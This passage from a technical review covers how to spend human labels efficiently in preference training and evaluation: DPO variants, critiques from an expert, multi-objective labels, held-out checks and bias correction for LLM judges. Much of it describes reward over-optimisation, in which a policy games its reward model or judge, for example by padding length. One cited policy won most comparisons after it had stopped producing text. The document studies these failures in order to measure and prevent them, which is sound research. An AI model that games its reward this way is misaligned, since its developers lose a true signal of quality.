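In the first experiment, each method chose between two policies that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labellers to say which policy they preferred overall. The modified method chose correctly in 90% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83%. In a simulation, the modified method did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after 14,000, but the simulated labels gave the exact difference in reward, which no person could give. With the real labels, the win rate against GPT-4 on difficult prompts rose only from 3.8%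 to 5.9%.

A simpler scale can also help. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two responses separately, choose between them, say whether the chosen one was slightly better, better or much better, and explain why. They could then train reward models on different kinds of answer about the same 6,766 pairs. Accuracy on a standard benchmark was 91.5% with plain choices and 92.7% when stronger preferences got more weight. Training on helpfulness ratings gave 93.0%, and training on the ratings and then the weighted choices gave 93.7%.

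The gain didn't clearly carry over to DPO. Weighting by strength changed the policy's win rates on two chat benchmarks by 0.6 points or less, well within the margin of error.

### Ratings

Lambert notes that developers usually train on relative judgements and keep any ratings as additional information. Ratings can take longer to give. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 27.3 seconds to rate a painting and 10.7 seconds to make a comparison. But *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in time for image captions, where a rating took only about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading.

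Ratings also hide small differences. When the HelpSteer2 annotators gave two responses the same helpfulness rating, they still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Choices have a different weakness, which is that they don't record the annotator's reasons. In *JudgmentBench*, researchers regenerated the weaker output in 300 pairs to reverse which output was longer, then had returning annotators judge the new pairs. The annotators had originally chosen the better output more often than chance, and the researchers estimate that length accounted for about 66% of that margin. A reward model trained on such choices could learn to reward length.

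The cheapest rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response, which users may give for free. DPO can't use it directly, because Z(x) cancels only when there are two responses to the same prompt. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) makes single ratings usable by training a second network to estimate the Z(x) term, but it doesn't compare their value with that of paired choices.

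### Training on an expert's written critiques

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether a reward model can learn more from an expert's critique than from a score. A strong language model played the expert, and the reward model started as a copy of the much weaker policy. There were two tasks:

- Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 judged them.
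- Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the plans.

For each story or plan, the expert wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100. To find the best achievable performance, Ye and Benton trained each policy directly on up to about 100,000 of the expert's scores. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They report every other method's improvement as a share of that gain.

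The first group of methods used in-context learning, which changes the reward model's prompt but not its parameters. The expert model read ten graded examples and wrote a grading rubric for the reward model. The researchers generated 10 or 20 rubrics, kept the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's, and trained the policy on the resulting scores. When the expert's scores began to fall, they collected new critiques and wrote new rubrics. They used most of the expert samples to choose rubrics and track over-optimisation.

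The second group fine-tuned the reward model to reproduce the expert's full critiques and scores, starting with several thousand of them. Every few hundred steps, the expert judged new responses from the current policy, and the reward model trained on those judgments too.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, plans |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model without expert critiques | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics | 35%, with 50 times fewer samples | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
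| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics helped Qwen3-8B, the weaker model, but those written after the first round added little. They didn't help Haiku 4.5, which did about as well with the original grading prompt. Putting the expert's graded examples directly into the prompt mostly failed, except when each story prompt had its own examples.

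The tenfold saving for Haiku 4.5 compares fine-tuning with a method that has the expert score every training response. The saving includes the benefit of having any reward model at all, so it doesn't show that a critique is worth ten preference labels. The smaller Haiku 4.5 run also started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update. *PERSONAJUDGE* found that a person takes about six minutes to make a choice and explain it aloud. At that rate, the first 3,000 critiques would take 300 hours.

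Critiques of later responses also mattered. When Ye and Benton restarted story training from the beginning with each version of the reward model, the versions trained on later responses recovered the whole gain, but the version trained only on the starting policy's responses did not. Choosing responses on which the reward model was uncertain gave no better rubrics than choosing at random.

They ran each method only once or twice, and the same expert supplied the feedback and judged the results. Human critiques may also be shorter and less consistent than a language model's.

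### Why scores alone were less robust

Ye and Benton also trained a reward model for stories on the expert's scores without the critiques, using as much data as in their largest fine-tuning run. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update, while the version trained on critiques needed updating only every 800 steps. Updating the score-only model with new scores restored its agreement with the expert, but this soon fell again.

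This is likely because scores, like choices, don't show which property of a response the expert cared about. If the stories with clichés are also short, a reward model may learn to penalise short stories. A critique that mentions the clichés helps prevent this mistake.

However, the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the critiques, because the score-only model gave its score directly, while the other model wrote out its reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning may itself make a reward model harder to exploit.

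In another test, Ye and Benton showed the reward model the expert's critique without the score and had it write its own assessment. They discarded assessments that mentioned the critique and trained the model to produce the rest without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the possible gain on stories, as much as training on both critiques and scores with the same amount of data. An expert who writes a good critique may therefore not need to give a score.

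### Other evidence on critiques

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, because both of their reward models wrote out reasoning before choosing. A model rewarded for every correct choice can often earn the reward by guessing, since there are only two options. Even strong models frequently chose correctly for bad reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly.

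They therefore gave the reward model extra credit when its choice was correct and its main criticisms matched those of a human annotator. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but that isn't the average of the seven scores it lists.) Policies trained with the two reward models differed more. The policy whose reward model was trained with critiques won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, averaged over four LLM judges.

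Only some of the pairs need human critiques, because a second model can learn to predict the extra credit for the rest. Giving the extra credit only to pairs with critiques did worse than ignoring the critiques.

How a developer uses the text also matters. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, a reward model trained to write explanations like the annotators' before choosing scored 88.1%, while one trained in the same format on only the choices scored 90.0%. The explanations were free-form and the dataset was small, so the model may have learned the annotators' wording better than their judgement.

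Critiques can also produce better responses to train on. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people highlighted the parts of a response they liked or disliked and ticked reasons. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then rewrote the disliked parts one at a time, and each new version was paired with the previous one as the preferred response.

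Choosing between two responses took 419 seconds, or 455 with all the highlighting, only 9% longer. Human judges rated the policy trained on the rewrites 169 Elo points above the one trained on ordinary choices, a win rate of about 73%. The 95% interval for that win rate is wide, from barely above 50% to 81%. Most of the gain remained when both policies trained on 277 pairs, so it didn't come mainly from having more pairs.

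The highlighting added 36 seconds, while the spoken explanations in *PERSONAJUDGE* added about five minutes. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators had to read a source document and two long responses before choosing, so they had done most of the thinking before they started highlighting. Marking a phrase and ticking a box is also quicker than explaining a decision aloud.

### Separate labels for several objectives

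A single choice can hide a conflict between objectives. If one response is more helpful and the other is safer, the label records only which consideration won. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, instead buy a label for one objective at a time. Their method, OGC-DPO, scores each combination of a response pair and an objective k by

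|q − pₖ| × novelty

where q is the chance that the current policy assigns to the first response being preferred, and pₖ is the estimated chance that it is better on objective k. Novelty is high when earlier labels for that objective taught the policy little about this kind of difference.

Suppose the first response has an 80% chance of being more helpful but a 20% chance of being safer. Any value of q differs from at least one of these probabilities by 0.3 or more, so the method tends to select pairs on which objectives conflict. Excluding such pairs lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

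Every method in the experiments received 1,800 labels from reward models. For Qwen3.5-9B with two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, OGC-DPO reached an average reward of 10.72, compared with 9.37 for random selection. With five objectives, the averages were 69.55 and 69.46, a difference smaller than the variation between evaluation runs.

Vu and colleagues count a judgment on each objective as a separate label, which makes sense if a doctor judges accuracy and a lawyer judges legal risk. But one person can often judge several objectives after a single reading, as the HelpSteer2 annotators did when they rated five qualities of each response.

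Suppose reading a pair takes 50 seconds and each judgement takes 5. Collecting 1,800 labels, each on a separate pair, takes 27.5 hours. In the same time, annotators could judge 1,320 pairs on all five objectives and provide 6,600 labels. The developer would then only need to choose the pairs. But the five labels on a pair give less information than five independent ones, because an annotator who likes a response overall may rate it highly on everything.

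### When to buy a plain choice

Asking only for a choice is usually better when responses are short. If explaining a choice makes it take six times as long, the annotator could have made five more choices in the extra time. The explanation would have to help at least as much as those five choices, and no study here shows that it does.

Asking only which response is better is also the safer option for a developer who trains with DPO alone, since ordinary DPO uses only which response won. The modified loss that uses strength of preference needs labellers who apply the scale consistently, and its gain with real labels was small. A developer who trains a separate reward model has more reason to ask how strong each preference is, because the question adds little time.

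Fine-tuning a reward model on critiques is risky with only a few hundred judgements. Ye and Benton found that training on a small number of critiques initially made the reward model agree less with the expert. A few critiques may be more useful for writing a rubric, provided that the rubric works better for grading than the original prompt.

LLM judges are an exception because they often write out their reasoning before choosing. The developer has already paid for that text, so keeping it and testing whether it improves the reward model costs nothing more.

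## Keeping labels back to check that the policy improved

A developer who uses every gold label for training has no reliable way to tell whether the policy improved. The reward model's score will almost certainly have risen, because the policy was trained to raise it. A lower DPO loss shows only that the policy fits the labels better. To find out whether the gold source prefers the new policy's responses, the developer has to collect labels on those responses and keep them out of training.

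### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation, in which true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of an annotator to label 100,000 pairs. They then fitted smaller reward models to these labels, optimised a policy against each one, and tracked both the small model's score and the large model's.

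They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. When the policy wrote n responses and the small reward model picked the best, the true improvement followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

where a sets how fast responses improve at first and b sets how fast the reward model's errors catch up. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with b · log d in place of b · d.

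Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.4. The improvement peaks at 0.625 when the reward model picks from about 12 responses, and disappears when it picks from about 1,400. If a better reward model halves b, the improvement peaks at 1.25 when the model picks from about 1,400 responses.

More labels raised the true score and narrowed the gap between the two scores. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training four times on the same labels made no difference. These were GPT-3 models with at most 3 billion parameters, and the probe that Galatolo and Beloucif trained on 500 labels did much better than chance on one dataset, so 2,000 isn't a general minimum.

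In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. A developer who relies on a penalty still has to choose its strength, and can't tell from the reward model's score when the policy has been over-optimized.

### How far a given number of labels can take the policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In a simplified model with normally distributed scores, they proved that the improvement can't exceed

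s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here s is the spread of the true scores, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of labels, and p is the share of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence can't raise this limit and may lead to over-optimisation, so the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels.

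Tests of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter simulated annotator and 600 to 300,000 labels. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak improvement, and a curve in log M explained 99.0%. Both curves flatten quickly as M grows. With noisy labels, log M fitted the same model's results slightly better, so it's unclear which curve is right.

The results for small budgets may not hold in practice, because every prompt had 300 labelled pairs. The 600 labels therefore covered only two prompts, whereas a developer would spread them over hundreds. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

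Labelling fresh responses reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a small policy, labelling responses to 1,000 prompts in each round. In the first round, the true score fell below zero at high divergence. By the fourth, it stayed positive at the same divergence, even when the reward model was trained only on the latest labels. Pooling the labels from every round worked best, and most methods improved little after the third round.

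Wolf and colleagues also found that over-optimised policies are hard to recover. Restarting from the original policy each round was safest, while continuing from the latest policy could worsen the problem. Ye and Benton likewise struggled to reverse over-optimisation. A developer should therefore check each policy before starting the next round from it.

### DPO over-optimises too

Policies trained with DPO can get worse with more training, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

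Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference policy. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies reached their highest win rates within the first quarter of the training data. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two methods, and the smallest policies were affected most.

Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward reliably predicted the win rate, so a developer can't use these measurements, which training already produces, to decide when to stop training.

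Changing the loss may help prevent over-optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found that all but one of the earlier methods it tested over-optimised at β = 0.01. Its own method avoided this over three runs, but a reward model scored the results, so a developer would still need to check with the gold source.

### How many comparisons a check needs

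Suppose a trained policy would win 55% of comparisons with the old one. To detect this, the developer has both policies answer n new prompts and asks the gold source to pick the better answer to each. The number of comparisons needed is

n = (z₁ · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is 0.5, the win rate if the policies are equally good, and p₁ is 0.55. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is about 780 comparisons.

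| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Share of 2,000 labels | Share of 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | More than the whole budget | 25% |
| 55% | 780 | 39% | 4% |
| 60% | 194 | 10% | 1% |
| 70% | 47 | 2% | 0.2% |

A developer with 20,000 labels can easily set aside enough to test for a 55% win rate. With 2,000, it may be better to set aside about 200 and accept that the check will often miss improvements that give a win rate below 60%.

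Holding labels back harms training less than their number suggests, because the curves Aouad and colleagues found are so flat. On either curve, holding back 780 of 2,000 labels loses a little over a fifth of what a tenfold increase in labels would add, and holding back 780 of 20,000 loses about 2%.

A developer choosing between two new policies should compare them directly. If one wins 55% of comparisons with the old policy and the other wins 60%, detecting that difference takes about 1,530 comparisons per policy. The Bradley–Terry formula implies that the better policy would win about 55% of direct comparisons, so about 780 in total would be enough.

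Labels from a check between rounds can go into the next round's training data. The developer then needs new prompts and labels for the next check, because the policy has trained on the old ones. Labels from the final check have no further use in training.

### The labels spent on tuning

Most developers also have to choose a value of β and when to stop training. For one loss and one model size, Rafailov and colleagues did seven training runs and saved five versions from each, which gave 35 policies. Checking each policy with 780 gold comparisons would take 27,300 labels, more than a 20,000-label budget.

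Using 100 comparisons per policy reduces the total to 3,500, but makes the winner look better than it is. Each measured win rate then has a standard error of 5 points. Even if all 35 policies were only as good as the old one, the top scorer would win about 60% of its comparisons by chance. The developer needs a new set of comparisons to measure how good the chosen policy is.

Checks like these used most of the expert's judgements in the rubric runs of Ye and Benton's May 2026 study. The expert graded 800 stories or 960 research plans to measure how well the candidate rubrics agreed with its grades, and another 100 responses for each over-optimisation check. The story run used about 3,000 expert judgements in all.

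They also tried to predict from the reward model's agreement with the expert whether further training would help. This prediction couldn't reliably replace checking the policy, because it was usually for improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. Their fine-tuned reward models were less prone to over-optimisation, so they could update these models at fixed intervals without regular checks.

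Published label counts often exclude the labels used for tuning. In the Google DeepMind experiment, choosing among saved versions of one offline policy took about as many simulator comparisons as training the online system. A developer can use fewer gold labels by ruling out the worst settings with a cheap judge and saving the gold labels for the last two or three policies.

### Correcting a cheap judge with gold labels

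A cheap LLM judge can also help with the final check if you use gold labels to measure its bias. Suppose the judge compares two policies on 10,000 prompts and prefers the new policy on 62% of them. The gold source labels a random 400 of these pairs and prefers the new policy on 54%, while the judge prefers it on 61% of the same pairs. The judge is therefore 7 points too favourable to the new policy, so the corrected win rate is 62 − 7 = 55%.

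Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. A more general version is

estimate = G + λ · (J_all − J_sample)

where G is the gold win rate on the sample, and J_all and J_sample are the judge's win rates on all the pairs and on the sample. Setting λ to 1 gives the 55% above. Setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's choices follow the gold source's. If they agree on 80% of the pairs in this example, it is about 0.61 and the estimate is 54.6%.

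With the best λ and plenty of cheap labels, the number of gold labels needed falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the cheap and gold labels. When both sources prefer each policy about half the time, 80% agreement means a correlation of 0.6 and a 36% reduction, so detecting a 55% win rate takes about 500 gold labels instead of 780. At 70% agreement, the reduction is only 16%.

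If a human label costs $1.30 and a judge label costs 1.5 cents, 10,000 judge labels cost $150. They save about $360 worth of human labels when the judge agrees with humans 80% of the time, but only about $160 worth at 70% agreement, which barely covers their cost.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its labels can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

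*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for the judge's true and false positive rates in its estimate. These rates can differ between kinds of response, which is useful if the judge is reliable on short answers but not long ones.

Whichever correction a developer uses, the gold labels should cover responses from the policy being tested. If training has made the answers longer, a judge that favours length may overrate the new policy much more than it did the last one.

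### Choosing which judgements the experts check

Gold labels are most useful where the judge is likely to be wrong. Suppose the judge makes mistakes on 5% of mathematics pairs and 35% of creative writing pairs, with equal numbers of each and no overall bias. The best plan puts about 73% of the gold labels on creative writing and needs 17% fewer in total than random sampling. Weighting each correction in inverse proportion to its chance of selection keeps the extra creative writing labels from distorting the result.

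In September 2026, Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues tested a more elaborate version in *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*. They worked with a homelessness nonprofit, whose staff had written about 40,000 notes on contacts with clients, to estimate whether more frequent contact would help clients find housing. An LLM could code each client's progress cheaply, but it was biased. It found milestones in about 1% of one year's notes, compared with an expert estimate of 4.6%.

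The method usually begins with a random batch of expert labels to learn where the predictions are uncertain. It then favours labelling cases that are uncertain and important to the policy under evaluation. To get a confidence interval of the same width, it needed 25% to 28% fewer expert labels than random sampling when measuring progress, and 26% to 31% fewer when measuring housing placements. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the reduction was 37% to 48%.

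These savings may not carry over to a win rate check. Chae and colleagues evaluated a policy using old records from a different one, so some records mattered much more than others. On the nonprofit's data, selecting by uncertainty alone recovered little of the gain. A developer who samples new responses from the policy under test doesn't have this mismatch between policies. The savings also came from labelling 30% to 60% of the available cases, a much larger share than in the example with 400 gold labels and 10,000 judge labels.

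Adding cheap labels can make an evaluation less precise. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, studied a method that predicts how good each response is by averaging real outcomes and cheap labels, then uses other real outcomes to remove the bias from the final estimate. If the cheap labels make the predictions worse, the final estimate becomes noisier even though the bias is removed.

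Suppose the old policy gave a response half the time, and we have ten real outcomes for that response. Each cheap label is as noisy as a real outcome and has a bias of 0.3 standard deviations. By their formula for a single response, adding four cheap labels reduces the part of the error that depends on labelling by 14%, while adding 100 increases it by 58%. If the bias is large enough, even the first cheap label increases this error.

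### How to read a claim about label efficiency

A claim that a method needs ten times fewer labels depends on who supplied the labels. In most of the experiments described here, a reward model or an LLM supplied them. Simulated annotators don't get tired and may follow a single consistent set of preferences. Gao and colleagues' annotator always chose the response with the higher score. When Aouad and colleagues added Bradley–Terry noise, about a third of the labels changed. Even a noisy simulator leaves out cases where people choose a response that only appears to be what they want. These experiments are better evidence about which method works best than about how many human labels it will need.

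If the judge that scores the trained policy also supplied the training labels, a high win rate may partly reflect the policy learning that judge's quirks. A different LLM judge is a useful check, but the two may share biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias, including a bias towards length, and found that even strong ones were highly susceptible to several. Human judgements are the best evidence if the claim is about what people prefer.

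Readers should look for average response lengths or a length-corrected win rate. Neither rules out other kinds of over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, and the policy still over-optimised.

A small difference in win rate between two methods can imply a large ratio between the numbers of labels they need. If ten times as many labels raise a method's win rate by 4 points, a second method that scores 1 point higher at the same budget appears to save 44% of the labels, because the first would need 1.8 times as many to match it. If the measured difference in this example is 2 points too high, the estimated ratio is 3.2 times its true value. The comparison therefore needs results from several training runs, and a confidence interval for the ratio as well as the win rate.

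Claims about label savings are easier to check on a graph with a logarithmic label axis. The horizontal gap between two curves shows the ratio of labels needed to reach the same result, and readers can see whether the gap stays constant, grows or disappears as the budget changes, which a single pair of points can't show. The curves should include small budgets, because a saving at 20,000 labels may not exist at 2,000.

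The baseline needs as much tuning as the new method. A DPO policy that performs best a quarter of the way through its data will look worse than it is if researchers test only the final version. Each method should get the same number of settings and saved versions to choose from, and the label count should include the comparisons used to make that choice.

A fair comparison also needs tests of mathematics, general knowledge and other abilities that training shouldn't damage. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, one policy won more than 70% of its comparisons even though it had stopped producing text.
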